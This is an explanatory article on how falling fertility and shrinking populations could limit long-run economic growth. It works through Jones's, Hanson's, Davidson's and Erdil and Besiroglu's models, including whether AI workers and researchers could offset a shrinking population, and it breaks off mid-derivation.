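# Population decline and forecasts of AI-driven explosive growth

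## What population decline and explosive growth mean, with the figures

Population decline is a lasting fall in the number of people in a country or, as most demographers expect later this century, in the world. Explosive growth means world output growing about ten times as fast as it does now, which advanced AI could cause, according to some forecasts. The two subjects belong to different fields, demography and the economics of growth, but they concern the same decades and would affect the economy in opposite ways. Fewer births eventually mean fewer workers, which slows economic growth in most theories. AI that could do what people do might make the number of workers matter far less.

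### Fertility, replacement and halving times

Demographers measure births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The St. Louis Fed's *Declining Fertility Rates across the World* derives it from the ordinary birth rate. If a country has 20 births a year per 1,000 people and half the people are women, it has 40 births per 1,000 women. If half of those women are of childbearing age, it has 80 births per 1,000 women of that age, or 0.08 each per year. Over 35 childbearing years, that adds up to 2.8 children per woman.

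The replacement rate is the fertility rate that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration. It is a little above 2 because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can become mothers. The Spectator's *The global fertility crisis is already here* calculates the rate for Britain. Parents there have 2.06 children for every girl, and 98% of girls survive to their reproductive years, so replacement is 2.06 divided by 0.98, or 2.1. Worldwide, only about 94% survive, so the same calculation gives 2.2, and the familiar 2.1 applies to rich countries.

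Dividing a country's fertility rate by the replacement rate of 2.1 gives the size of each generation relative to the one before it. At a rate of 1.05, each generation is half as large as its parents', so with about 30 years between generations the population halves every 30 years. At 1.48 the ratio is 0.70, so two generations shrink the population to 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49, and halving takes about 60 years. For any fertility rate F below replacement, the halving time in years is roughly 30 × ln 2 / ln(2.1/F). Rates this low are now common. Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think* lists Turkey at 1.48 and Colombia at 1.06. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, followed every age group separately and found a halving time of 40 years at a fertility rate of 1.2, close to the 37 years the rule gives.

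A low fertility rate today can overstate the eventual shortfall in births, because when women postpone having children, this year's births fall even if each woman ends up with as many children as before. Since 2010, the US rate has been below the number of children women have by their early forties, according to the Council on Contemporary Families' *How Do We Know When Fertility Is Too Low?* But postponement cannot explain a rate near 1 that lasts for decades.

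Population can keep growing long after fertility falls below replacement, because large generations from earlier decades are still having children and their own parents are still alive. Demographers call this momentum. In Japan, fertility fell below replacement in 1974, deaths first exceeded births in 2005, and the population began to shrink in 2012 (Weil 2024, *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*).

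The working-age population, defined as people aged 15 to 64 or 20 to 64, starts to fall before the total population does. Small generations reach working age after about 20 years, while their grandparents may live another 20 or more. In *Global Labor Mobility between Shrinking and Growing Labor Forces*, Pritchett (2026) expects the number of people aged 15 to 64 to fall in the coming decades in the richest countries, China and the former Soviet Union, while the number over 65 rises. Both changes raise the old-age dependency ratio, which is the number of older people per working-age adult. Weil cites a projection for the euro area, at constant immigration, in which the ratio rises from 35% in 2019 to 57% in 2050, or from nearly three working-age adults for each older person to fewer than two.

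The European Commission's *Long-term labour market implications of demographic changes in the EU* (2026) forecasts that more women and older people will take jobs, but that this will make up for only part of the lost workforce. The EU's total population falls only slightly over the same period, from a peak of 453 million in 2029 to 445 million in 2050, so the total does not show most of the change.

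### When world population peaks

The standard projection of world population is the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (UN Population Division, 2024), which was still the UN's flagship projection in September 2026. It has world population peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084 (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026, *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*). It gives an 80% probability that the peak will come this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

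Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the journalist Derek Thompson that world fertility fell below replacement in 2023, give or take a year, and that population will peak in about 2055 (Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*). Later in 2026, he and Patrick Norrick published a population model (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, *Terra Incognita*, 2026). According to the Chinese news outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, *新研究*, 2026), population in the model peaks in 2056 at 9.0 billion, 1.3 billion fewer than the UN expects.

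Part of the disagreement is about whether world fertility is already below the replacement rate, which is near 2.2 children per woman. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) compares current estimates of 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the UN and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau. These are so close to replacement that a small error could change the answer, and some of the UN's errors have been large. It estimated 705,000 births in Colombia in a year when the national statistical agency counted 510,000, and it predicted 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, when the real figure was 230,000. Data from parts of sub-Saharan Africa are poor, as Fernández-Villaverde concedes, so nobody can determine the exact year in which world fertility falls below replacement.

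In the UN's central scenario, fertility in countries whose populations have already peaked rises slowly to 1.4 by 2100. The UN bases this on 39 countries where fertility fell below 2 and then recovered for at least ten years. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) reports that of 55 countries and territories with fertility below 1.5 by 2006, 40 later saw a rise of at least 0.2, but 32 of those 40 have since fallen back below 1.5. Past forecasts have also been too high. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that the UN's 1994 projections put OECD members' average fertility in 2025 at 2.01, while the 2024 projections put it at 1.46.

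There is little theoretical reason to expect fertility to return to 2.1. Before the industrial era, Weil explains, population growth lowered living standards, which in turn reduced births and raised deaths, and this held fertility close to replacement for most of history. In rich countries neither link works any more. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick reach the same view from data on 236 countries since 1950. In the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they report downward trends in 219 countries and no levelling off in any. Weil cautions, however, that the confident population forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s, which predicted disaster from too many births, failed badly.

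On this evidence the lower path looks more likely than the UN's central one. It is less radical than it sounds, since it nearly matches the UN's own low-fertility scenario. The workforce would be about the same size under the two paths for the next two decades, because almost everyone who will be of working age in 2045 is already alive.

The differences are much wider by country. Benzell and colleagues give the UN's figures for four places, and the last column below adds the halving time, calculated with the rule above.

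| | Fertility rate, 2020–25 | Population, 2024 | Population, 2100 | Change | Years to halve at that fertility, without migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.72 | 51.7 million | 22.0 million | −57% | 19 |
| China | 1.02 | 1,419 million | 638.7 million | −55% | 29 |
| Western Europe | 1.54 | 199.3 million | 185.4 million | −7% | 67 |
| United States | 1.57 | 344.9 million | 421.0 million | +22% | 71 |

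Western Europe and the United States have almost the same fertility. The American population grows in the projection mainly because the UN assumes high immigration, and Benzell and colleagues think the UN may well lower that assumption given current US policy. South Korea's row shows how much the assumed recovery and momentum reduce the projected decline. Halving four times in 76 years would leave the country with about 6% of its present population, but the UN expects it to keep 43%.

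### What explosive growth means

Explosive growth usually means growth of world output above 30% a year, a definition from Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and one growing at 30% doubles in a little over two and a half. After 25 years, the first is 1.6 times its original size and the second about 700 times.

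Explosive growth has never happened before, and the economists in the long-run survey that Davidson consulted did not expect it. Their average forecast for growth per person to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and each of them thought it 90% likely that growth would stay below 5%. However, the survey included no questions about AI and gave them data only from the twentieth century. Over a longer period, growth has sped up enormously. In the series Davidson uses, world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

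One explanation for that acceleration is a feedback loop between population and ideas. New ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880 because families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and growth settled at a steady rate. Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop and cause explosive growth, with output paying for more AI systems as it once supported more people. Under the same theory, growth slows if AI does not restore the loop and the number of researchers stops growing. Davidson considers both outcomes plausible.

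### Workers, productivity and tasks

An economy's output is the number of workers multiplied by output per worker, so their growth rates add. If output per worker rises 2% a year and the workforce shrinks 1% a year, the economy grows 1%. The UN's figures for China imply that its population will fall by an average of about 1% a year to 2100. That loss is large for a country growing at 2% a year but tiny for one growing at 30%. Fewer workers alone therefore could not stop a takeoff that was already under way. To prevent or limit explosive growth, a shrinking population would have to keep the takeoff from starting or leave a shortage that machines cannot fill.

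Output per worker has two sources of its own. One is capital deepening, a rise in the machines, buildings and software behind each worker. The other is total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labour and capital combined, which economists use as their measure of technical progress. The standard accounting formula is:

growth of output = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

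Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, about one third. Suppose TFP grows 1% a year, capital grows 2%, and the workforce shrinks 1%. Output then grows by 1 + 0.67 − 0.67, or 1%, and output per worker by 2%. Half of that 2% comes from technical progress and half from capital deepening, since capital per worker grows 3% a year and raises output per worker by a third as much.

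In this framework, capital alone cannot sustain growth. With a fixed number of workers, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because there are fewer people to operate each machine. Economists call machines an accumulable input because an economy can build more of them from its own output, which it cannot do with workers. AI and robots that could fully replace workers would make labour accumulable too. Extra machines would then not need extra people to run them, and the diminishing returns that hold growth down today would largely disappear.

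Full replacement of workers is an extreme case, and the task-based model covers partial replacement. It treats output as the product of many separate tasks, each done by people or machines, depending on which is cheaper. If an hour's packing costs a warehouse $20 by hand and $25 by robot, the warehouse keeps its packers. It switches to robots if packers grow scarce and their wage reaches $30, or if the robot's cost drops to $15. Automation can therefore spread because machines improve or because labor becomes more expensive.

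The effect of automating some tasks on total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If an economy has two equally important tasks, and machines multiply the output of one a hundredfold while people do the other as before, total output rises tenfold when ε is 1. When ε is 0.5, total output almost doubles, and no further improvement in the machines can raise it past double its original level. The human task is then a weak link, an essential task whose slow progress limits total output. If the number of people doing it also falls each year and they become no more productive, total output eventually shrinks with their number.

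### The four roles of people

People enter growth forecasts in four capacities, and a falling population affects each of them differently.

In semi-endogenous growth theory, technical progress comes from people's ideas, which get harder to find. Each further 1% of progress takes more research than the last, so lasting growth needs an ever larger research effort. Over the past 80 years, the number of researchers has grown exponentially while growth per person has held steady. The theory predicts that growth will slow if the number of researchers stops rising. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) finds that living standards stagnate if the population shrinks without end.

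People are also workers, and population decline affects this role soonest because the working-age population falls before the total does. In the task-based model, this is the role in which people compete directly with machines.

People give firms a reason to invest by buying what they produce. The number of buyers falls later than the number of workers because retired people keep consuming, but firms that expect a smaller market may build less and adopt new technology more slowly. Household savings also pay for factories and data centres. Households typically save during working life and spend in old age, so ageing can make capital plentiful or scarce, depending on how many retired people own wealth and how heavily pension taxes fall on the young. Benzell and colleagues simulate this balance for the whole world.

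AI can perform tasks and may produce ideas, so it competes with people as a worker and possibly as an inventor. But an AI system has no household. Its earnings go to its owners, and people still decide how much of that income to spend or save.

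## The case that fewer people means fewer ideas and stalled growth

The argument that a shrinking population ends economic growth starts from the fact that many people can use the same idea at once. In his slides for *The End of Economic Growth?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that only one patient can use a given hour of a surgeon's time and only one buyer can burn a given barrel of oil, but everyone can use the invention of the mRNA vaccine against COVID-19.

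A country that doubles its population must double its machines to keep each worker as well equipped as before, but everyone can use its existing ideas. Income per person therefore depends on machines per person and on the total stock of ideas, which grows faster when more people add to it. Ideas also cross borders, so their growth depends on the population of all the countries that produce them, and that may one day be the whole world. Two-thirds of the world's people already live in countries with fewer than two births per woman, according to Geruso and Spears's *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026).

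### Jones's model

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones reduces the argument to three equations:

Y = A^σ × N

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

N = N₀ × e^(−ηt)

In the first equation, Y is output, A is the stock of ideas and N is the number of people. Dividing both sides by N gives income per person, y = A^σ, so people get richer only when the stock of ideas grows. Everyone in the model works and has ideas at the same time, so the model needs no separate research sector.

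The second equation describes how fast ideas accumulate. The constant α sets the general productivity of research and is unrelated to the capital share in the growth-accounting formula. The exponent λ allows for duplication. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of people less than doubles the flow of ideas. The exponent β sets how much harder each further 1% of progress becomes as knowledge builds up. In the third equation, the population falls at a constant rate η, so η = 0.01 means a fall of 1% a year.

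The simplest case is β = 0 and λ = 1, where ideas do not get harder to find. Growth models from around 1990, such as Paul Romer's, worked this way. A constant population then produces constant growth for ever. With a population falling by 1% a year, the growth rate itself falls by 1% of its value each year, from 1% to 0.99%, then 0.98%, and so on. These ever smaller additions have a finite sum, equal to the initial growth rate g divided by η. Final income per person is

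y* = y₀ × e^(g/η)

If g and η are both 1%, the exponent is 1 and final income is 2.7 times today's, the same total growth as a hundred years at the present pace.

If β is above zero, growth needs more than a constant population. The growth rate of A can stay constant only if N^λ rises as fast as A^β. Long-run growth of income per person then equals γ times population growth, where γ = λσ/β. A constant population still gets richer without limit, but ever more slowly. A shrinking population does not, and the reason takes one step of algebra. Moving A^(−β) to the other side of the second equation shows that A^β increases each year by an amount proportional to N^λ. If N shrinks exponentially, those increases also add up to a finite total, so A has a ceiling. In terms of income, the ceiling is

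y* = y₀ × (1 + g/(γη))^(γ/λ)

Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, after a 2019 book on falling fertility. Living standards level off while the population shrinks towards zero.

### How much growth is left

The height of the ceiling depends mostly on β. Jones takes its value from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with technical progress across industries, products and firms. They found effort rising and progress per researcher falling everywhere they looked. The density of transistors on a computer chip still doubled about every two years, but that took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the United States as a whole, research productivity halves every 13 years, according to a passage from the same work quoted in Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation*. At that rate, the country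 must double its research effort every 13 years to hold growth steady.

These estimates imply a β of about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is three quarters. Either way, γ is about a third. With 1% initial growth and a 1% annual population decline, final income is (1 + 3)^(1/3), or 1.59, times today's with the first pair of values, and the square root of 3.67, or 1.91, times today's with the second. Jones rounds these to a gain of 60 to 90%. The table shows the three cases over time, using his formulas.

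| Years from now | Population, share of today's | Income per person, β = 0 | Income per person, β = 2, λ = 0.75 | Income per person, β = 3, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 1.48 | 1.35 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.88 | 1.55 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 14% | 2.37 | 1.75 | 1.53 |
| Limit | 0% | 2.72 | 1.91 | 1.59 |

Income growing at a steady 1% a year would be more than seven times today's after 200 years. In the last column, growth drops from 1% to under 0.3% within 50 years.

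Jones reports that the economy would get halfway to its ceiling in 85 to 133 years if ideas get harder to find, and in about 250 years if they do not. He presents these figures alongside an example in which the population falls by 1% a year, but they fit a decline of 0.5%. At 1%, his formula gives 49 to 73 years in the first case and 97 in the second. A slower decline also raises the ceiling. At 0.5% a year, final income would be 1.9 to 2.5 times today's if ideas get harder to find, or 7.4 times if they do not.

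### Why acting late can fail

In a longer version of the model, people choose how many children to have. Parents value their own children but ignore the ideas those children would contribute to everyone else, so they have fewer than would be best for society. Jones compares their choice with that of an imaginary planner who counts those ideas and maximises the welfare of a typical family line. In his calibration, the population falls by 0.5% a year when families choose, while the planner would have it grow by 1.16% a year, with income per person rising 0.43% a year for ever.

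Even a planner may choose population decline if they take over late. The planner values an extra child both as a family member and as a source of ideas. When the population is small and the stock of knowledge is large, new ideas add almost nothing in proportion to that stock, so a child's value as a source of ideas approaches zero. The planner then wants no more children than the parents do, and the population keeps shrinking. In the calibration, this happens if the planner takes over once productivity growth has fallen to about 0.1% a year, but growth recovers if the planner takes over at 0.25%.

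Jones's equations imply that an economy with 1% productivity growth and a population falling by 0.5% a year would take about 240 years to reach that threshold. He told Gilson (2022), in *Baby Bust*, that the problem is "not right around the corner". The benefits of raising fertility would also be slow to arrive. Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, finds that a return to replacement fertility would lower American living standards for several decades.

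The trap is a less robust result than the income ceiling because it depends on the planner's preferences. Jones assumes that extra consumption loses its value to people at a particular rate as they get richer. If it loses value somewhat faster, the planner in his baseline calibration heads for the Empty Planet no matter how early the takeover happens. Samuel Kortum, a Yale economist who discussed *The End of Economic Growth?* at the Hoover Institution in June 2022, also doubted the planner's preferences. At one level of knowledge per person, the planner is indifferent between endless growth and a vanishing population. Kortum concluded that either the preferences need rewriting or economists should rethink their aversion to a slow-growing world. He said he was not sure he cared if the last million people on Earth were "only 2.7 times richer than us".

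### Hanson's count of the years left

The economist Robin Hanson ties innovation to the size of the whole economy in his Overcoming Bias post *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*. He argues that inventors use up the easiest ideas first, but that a richer and more knowledgeable world also searches better. Because growth has been roughly exponential for a long time, he infers that the two effects about cancel out. An economy that has shrunk to 40% of its peak would therefore produce at most 40% as many innovations a year as it did at the peak. It may produce fewer, because a smaller market spreads the fixed costs of complex systems over fewer buyers, and firms would patch old systems instead of replacing them.

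In Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson turns this into a number of years. He supposes that the world economy keeps doubling every D years until some date and then halves every H years for ever. He treats innovation as proportional to output, so the total still to come after that date is finite, and he asks how long a growing economy would take to produce the same amount. Starting from the same size, the growing economy produces an amount proportional to D × (2^(T/D) − 1) in T years, and the shrinking one an amount proportional to H over all time. Setting the two equal gives

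T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every 23.9 years, close to the average since 1980, and that the switch to decline is 30 years away. He uses the population's halving time as a stand-in for the economy's.

| Halving time H | T | Total, with the 30 years before the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 28.0 | 58.0 |
| 60 years | 43.3 | 73.3 |
| 120 years | 61.9 | 91.9 |

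The first two rows correspond to fertility rates of 1.05 and 1.48. Hanson pairs the third with 1.68, but if replacement is 2.1, a halving time of 120 years implies a rate of about 1.77. The totals measure innovation in years of progress at a growing world's pace, but that innovation would take much longer to arrive. Hanson thinks the totals are slightly too high because a real economy would slow before it started to shrink.

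He concludes that the world can expect at most a century's worth of further innovation, and maybe only half that, before a pause of several centuries. Any technology that could end the pause, including life extension and artificial wombs, has to arrive before it begins. He thinks human-level AI will be hard to develop in time, and harder still if governments deliberately slow it down.

The date of the switch is the least certain input. A switch in 30 years fits Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's projection that the population will peak in the 2050s, but the UN's central projection puts the peak in 2084. A switch in 60 years would raise the middle estimate from 73 to 103. The economy may also keep growing after the population peaks, as long as income per person rises faster than the population falls, and by Hanson's own assumption innovation would grow with it. Hanson accepts that the economy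 might peak before or after the population, but thinks that such corrections cannot change the answer much.

Several readers of Overcoming Bias objected that innovation in a shrinking world slows down but never stops. Productivity does keep rising in Jones's model, but an endless series of improvements can still add up to a limited total. Hanson replied by comparing each period's output with the total so far. In an economy that doubles every 24 years, the latest 24 years account for half of all output so far, while in a shrinking economy the latest period's share falls towards zero. One reader estimated that the remaining innovation equals 150 years of today's output, assuming the economy starts shrinking in 30 years and then halves every 60. The exact sum is about 117 years.

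Another reader pointed out that the Renaissance followed the Black Death, which had killed half of Europe's people. But that was a single loss, and the population later recovered. In Jones's model, a population that never stops shrinking puts a ceiling on the stock of ideas, while a one-time loss only slows its growth.

In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson predicts that insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, will eventually make the world's population grow again. Jones mentions the same possibility and notes that fertility among Israel's ultra-Orthodox has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. Both arguments therefore apply for as long as the decline lasts, which could still be a very long time.

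### Talent, schooling and capital

Kortum's main reply to Jones was that the world uses little of the ingenuity it already has. Jones has made the same point, and For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes him on "finding new Einsteins" among people whom poverty in China and India, or barriers against women, have kept out of research. Past growth also suggests there is room to make better use of people's talents. In a passage that the blog Cold Takes reproduces, Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth in recent decades to population growth, and more than 80% of the total to rising education, a growing share of people in research and a better match between people and jobs.

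Such gains are large but finite, because the share of people in research cannot exceed 100%. Under Jones's formula, if the number of people effectively looking for ideas doubled overnight and then fell by 1% a year as before, final income would be 1.9 to 2.3 times today's, instead of 1.6 to 1.9 times. After a tenfold jump, it would be 3.1 to 4.0 times today's. Better research institutions, which some of Hanson's readers proposed, would likewise raise the productivity of the people available only once. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with capital and research spending included. In its model, a higher saving rate or a larger research sector raises the level of output, but long-run growth still depends on population growth.

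Kortum accepts that these are effects on the level of income, but argues that they delay the problem. At a 1% annual decline, one doubling of the effective research population makes up for 69 years of shrinkage. This is the best argument against expecting growth to stall this century, but it does not remove the ceiling.

Education could in principle do more, if each generation learned more than the last without limit. Jones thinks this unlikely. Sixteen years of schooling would have to raise each generation's level of education by the same percentage over the last, and he finds no sign of such rising returns to schooling in data on individuals. *Human Capital-based Growth with Depopulation and Class-size Effects* (Bucci, Carbonari and colleagues, 2024) describes several models that reach the opposite conclusion. In one, by Feichtinger and co-authors, adding investment in education shrinks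 the range of conditions that lead to the Empty Planet, and can eliminate it for reasonable parameter values. In another, by Strulik, growth continues even when the returns to education diminish.

The evidence so far supports Jones. Bucci and colleagues cite an estimate by Siskova and co-authors that a 10% fall in fertility goes with an increase of only about 1.2% in human capital (skills and health) per person. Fully offsetting a 10% smaller population would take an 11% increase. The offset is even weaker in countries whose populations are already shrinking.

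A third reply is that a shrinking population leaves more capital per head, because each generation inherits the machines and buildings of a larger one. In the model in Sasaki and Hoshida (2017), *The Effects of Negative Population Growth*, this keeps income per person rising even though, within a finite time, nobody works in research any more and technical progress fades. However, capital in their model never wears out. Jones shows that if it does, capital per head can rise for ever only if the population shrinks faster than the capital depreciates. He notes that populations decline by 1% a year or less, while capital depreciates by 3%, 5% or more. The UN estimated that Japan, the fastest-shrinking of the countries singled out in Daitoh (2020), *Rates of Population Decline in Solow and Semi-Endogenous Growth Models*, would shrink by 0.53% a year in 2025–30. A country that kept South Korea's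 fertility rate of 0.72 for ever would shrink by 3.6% a year, which is faster than 3% depreciation but slower than 5%.

At realistic rates of population decline, inherited capital gives a one-time gain in income per person. With 5% depreciation and a capital share of one third, moving from 1% annual population growth to 1% annual decline raises long-run income per person by about a fifth. If people and machines are poor substitutes, even unlimited capital per person produces only limited output per person. Jones asks whether a Robinson Crusoe alone with all of Earth's land and resources would really be extremely rich.

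Daitoh tries to lower the threshold by including what a shrinking population saves on raising children. Lowering it from 5% to 1% would require each child to cost four times the average capital per person. Daitoh also applies the cost to the net change in population, so a shrinking country has a negative child-rearing cost, which overstates the saving. An older model by Christiaans, which Daitoh reviews, gives a worse outcome than Jones's. In that model, new knowledge comes from investment, and income per person falls as the population shrinks. In Daitoh's numerical example with 5% depreciation, income per person would rise only if the population shrank by more than about 15% a year.

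Jones's forecast could also be too optimistic, because his model assumes that knowledge is never lost and so living standards never fall. He adds that if knowledge decayed at a steady rate, a shrinking population would grow poorer. Tasmania is a small precedent, since its people lost technologies over thousands of years of isolation. But the economist Michael Kremer, who drew attention to the case, thought such losses were of limited importance for the world as a whole.

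### What the authors allow AI to change

Jones wrote in 2022 that AI might improve the production of ideas enough for living standards to keep growing while the population declines. He listed this among several reasons his model's forecast could be wrong, along with an end to death from ageing and disease. He has since given this possibility far more weight. According to economics writer Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, Jones argued at the Progress Conference that slowing population growth will constrain long-term economic growth and that AI scientists are the only way to avoid this.

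Hanson accepts that machines could replace the missing people entirely if they are cheap enough and arrive before the economy has shrunk too far. But he also shows a limit to partial automation. Innovation still halts when he adds capital to Jones's model, and it halts with any number of inputs if just one essential input keeps shrinking exponentially. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick name slow growth as a main consequence of low fertility, and they give AI one sentence in the closing remarks of *Terra Incognita*: "All of this could change with AI".

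In Jones's equations, a tool that gave every researcher a one-time tenfold increase in productivity would have the same effect as the tenfold jump in talent, and income would still level off at three or four times today's. For income to grow without a ceiling, total research effort by people and machines must stop shrinking. Growth at a steady rate requires research effort to rise, by 3% for every 1% of progress if β is 3.

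## The case that AI can replace population growth as the source of ideas

In Jones's equations, research effort shrinks with the population because people are the only researchers. Economists who make the case for AI keep the equations but drop that assumption. If machines can do research, and output can be used to build more machines, research effort can grow while the population falls. These economists think a similar process drove growth for most of history, when rising output led to more people instead of more machines.

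### How people and ideas fed each other

Before the industrial era, extra output fed more people instead of making them richer for long, and a larger population had more ideas. Kremer built a model of this loop in 1993. In it, a larger population grows faster because it has more inventors, and world population followed that pattern until the late twentieth century. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, list the doubling times:

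| Year | World population | Years until it doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 million | 1,100 |
| 1100 | 400 million | 660 |
| 1760 | 800 million | 140 |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 60 |
| 1960 | 3.2 billion | 40 |
| 2000 | 6.4 billion | – |

The next doubling would take the world to 12.8 billion, which it never reaches in the UN's central projection.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, technology was most advanced in the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa, which had the most people. The Americas came next, then Australia, then Tasmania. The comparison supports the loop but doesn't show how strong it was, because it covers only a few regions and early population figures are rough.

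Jones's equation for ideas shows when such a loop accelerates. Suppose people and their tools account for a share k of production and land for the rest. If income per person always returns to the same low level, the population N is proportional to output Y. Output then grows in proportion to A^(σ/(1−k)), and so does the population. Putting that in place of N gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λσ/(1−k) − β)

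If the exponent is positive, growth speeds up as ideas accumulate. When σ and λ are 1 and β is 3, the value of β that fits recent American data, the exponent is positive if land's share is below one third. Nobody knows β for the distant past, so the calculation shows only that the feedback loop can more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The loop broke around 1880, when richer parents began to have fewer children, and the exponent in the equation dropped to −β. Growth then slows unless the population rises for some other reason. Davidson points out that theories based on ideas therefore correctly predict that growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, add that the growth rate of world output stopped rising in the mid-twentieth century, as population growth slowed in middle- and high-income countries.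 They still give some weight to rival theories that attribute growth to institutions such as property rights, under which more researchers would not necessarily speed up growth.

Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a simple curve to world output since 10,000 BCE, and the curve reaches infinity by 2047. Output cannot become infinite. The curve also keeps accelerating through the period when the loop broke, so it works as a forecast only if something restores the loop.

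### Machines as the input that output can build

Davidson's conclusion that AI could restore the loop rests on theories of ideas and also on ordinary growth models, which economists designed to explain the steady growth of the past century. Most of these models predict explosive growth if capital can substitute very well for labour.

Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote their paper at the research organisation Epoch AI, put a number on this. In their model, machines make all the goods and do all the research. In the notation used here, growth accelerates if

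λσ/β + k > 1

where k is now the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines rises by 1%. Bloom and colleagues' estimates put the first term at 0.32 for the American economy, so k has to exceed only 0.68. If doubling every machine doubled output, k would be 1 and the economy would pass easily. The authors allow for a lower k because some inputs, such as land, cannot double.

Their second argument doesn't require new ideas. Computer hardware at the time supplied about 2 × 10^18 operations a year per dollar, and one best guess is that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. An AI worker that used computing power as efficiently as a brain would therefore cost about $15,000. Without technological progress, output in their model grows by more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that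 the economy saves and invests. At $15,000 per worker, a saving rate of 20% is enough, which is in line with past rates in Western countries.

At that price, replacing lost workers would be cheap. If the United States lost 1% of its 165 million workers in a year, 1.65 million digital replacements would cost about $25 billion.

This result depends heavily on the cost estimate. If an AI worker cost $30,000, the economy would have to save 32% of its output, and at $150,000 it would have to save all of it. The estimate also covers only computing and electricity, whereas a machine that lays bricks or lifts patients needs a body. But Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that hardware never gets cheaper, which is pessimistic.

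They add that automation concentrated in a few years could push output growth above 30% for a while, even if growth later fell back.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the literature and separate the automation of production from the automation of research. In their simplest case, machines can do everything people can, so total output is what machines produce plus what people produce. The economy then grows about as fast as its stock of machines, even without technical progress. If $100 of machines produces $80 of goods a year, owners reinvest half of that, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the stock grows 30% a year, and people soon produce a negligible share of output. If the machines also get better at building machines, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

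Trammell and Korinek are less sure about automating research alone. Automating research speeds up growth if many automated researchers can work in parallel, but growth may stay bounded if something else limits research. Their review therefore gives the production of goods a larger role in a takeoff than a focus on ideas suggests.

Hanson, who expects innovation to pause for centuries if the world economy shrinks, made an early version of this case. In his 2001 model, as described by Erdil and Besiroglu, expensive machines at first do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people, and later do most jobs. Output grows 4.3% a year before this shift and about 40% a year afterward, which is roughly the rate at which computing capacity was improving.

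Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. By their account, Davidson gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that both forecasts apply growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. In its response, *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, treats both works as useful thought experiments with limited methods.

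### When a falling population still matters

If machines do everything, the number of people hardly matters, almost by assumption. Partial automation is the harder case, and a small extension of Jones's model shows how much population matters then. The illustration is this reference's own. Let K be the stock of machines, including computers, and let machines do a share k of the tasks that make goods and a share a of research tasks:

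Y = A^σ × K^k × N^(1−k)

research effort = K^a × N^(1−a)

growth rate of A = α × (research effort)^λ × A^(−β)

The first two formulas assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, is 1. If ε is below 1, the tasks left to people would hold growth back more.

Suppose also that the stock of machines grows in proportion to output. This is roughly true when people invest a steady share of their income, although machines would lag behind output in a very fast takeoff. Replacing K with Y in the first formula makes output proportional to A^(σ/(1−k)) × N. Research effort is then proportional to A^(aσ/(1−k)) × N, and the third formula becomes

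growth rate of A = constant × N^λ × A^(aλσ/(1−k) − β)

Automation therefore lowers β to β − aλσ/(1−k). The population still enters with power λ, even if machines do all the research, because people do some of the work that produces the output that pays for the machines.

If the new β is positive, a shrinking population still puts a ceiling on income, though a higher one. If it is negative, call it −b. New ideas then make the next ones come faster, while the falling population slows them all down. Growth explodes only if b times the initial growth rate of ideas, g, is greater than λη, where η is the rate of population decline. The time this takes is

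T = −ln(1 − λη/(bg)) / (λη)

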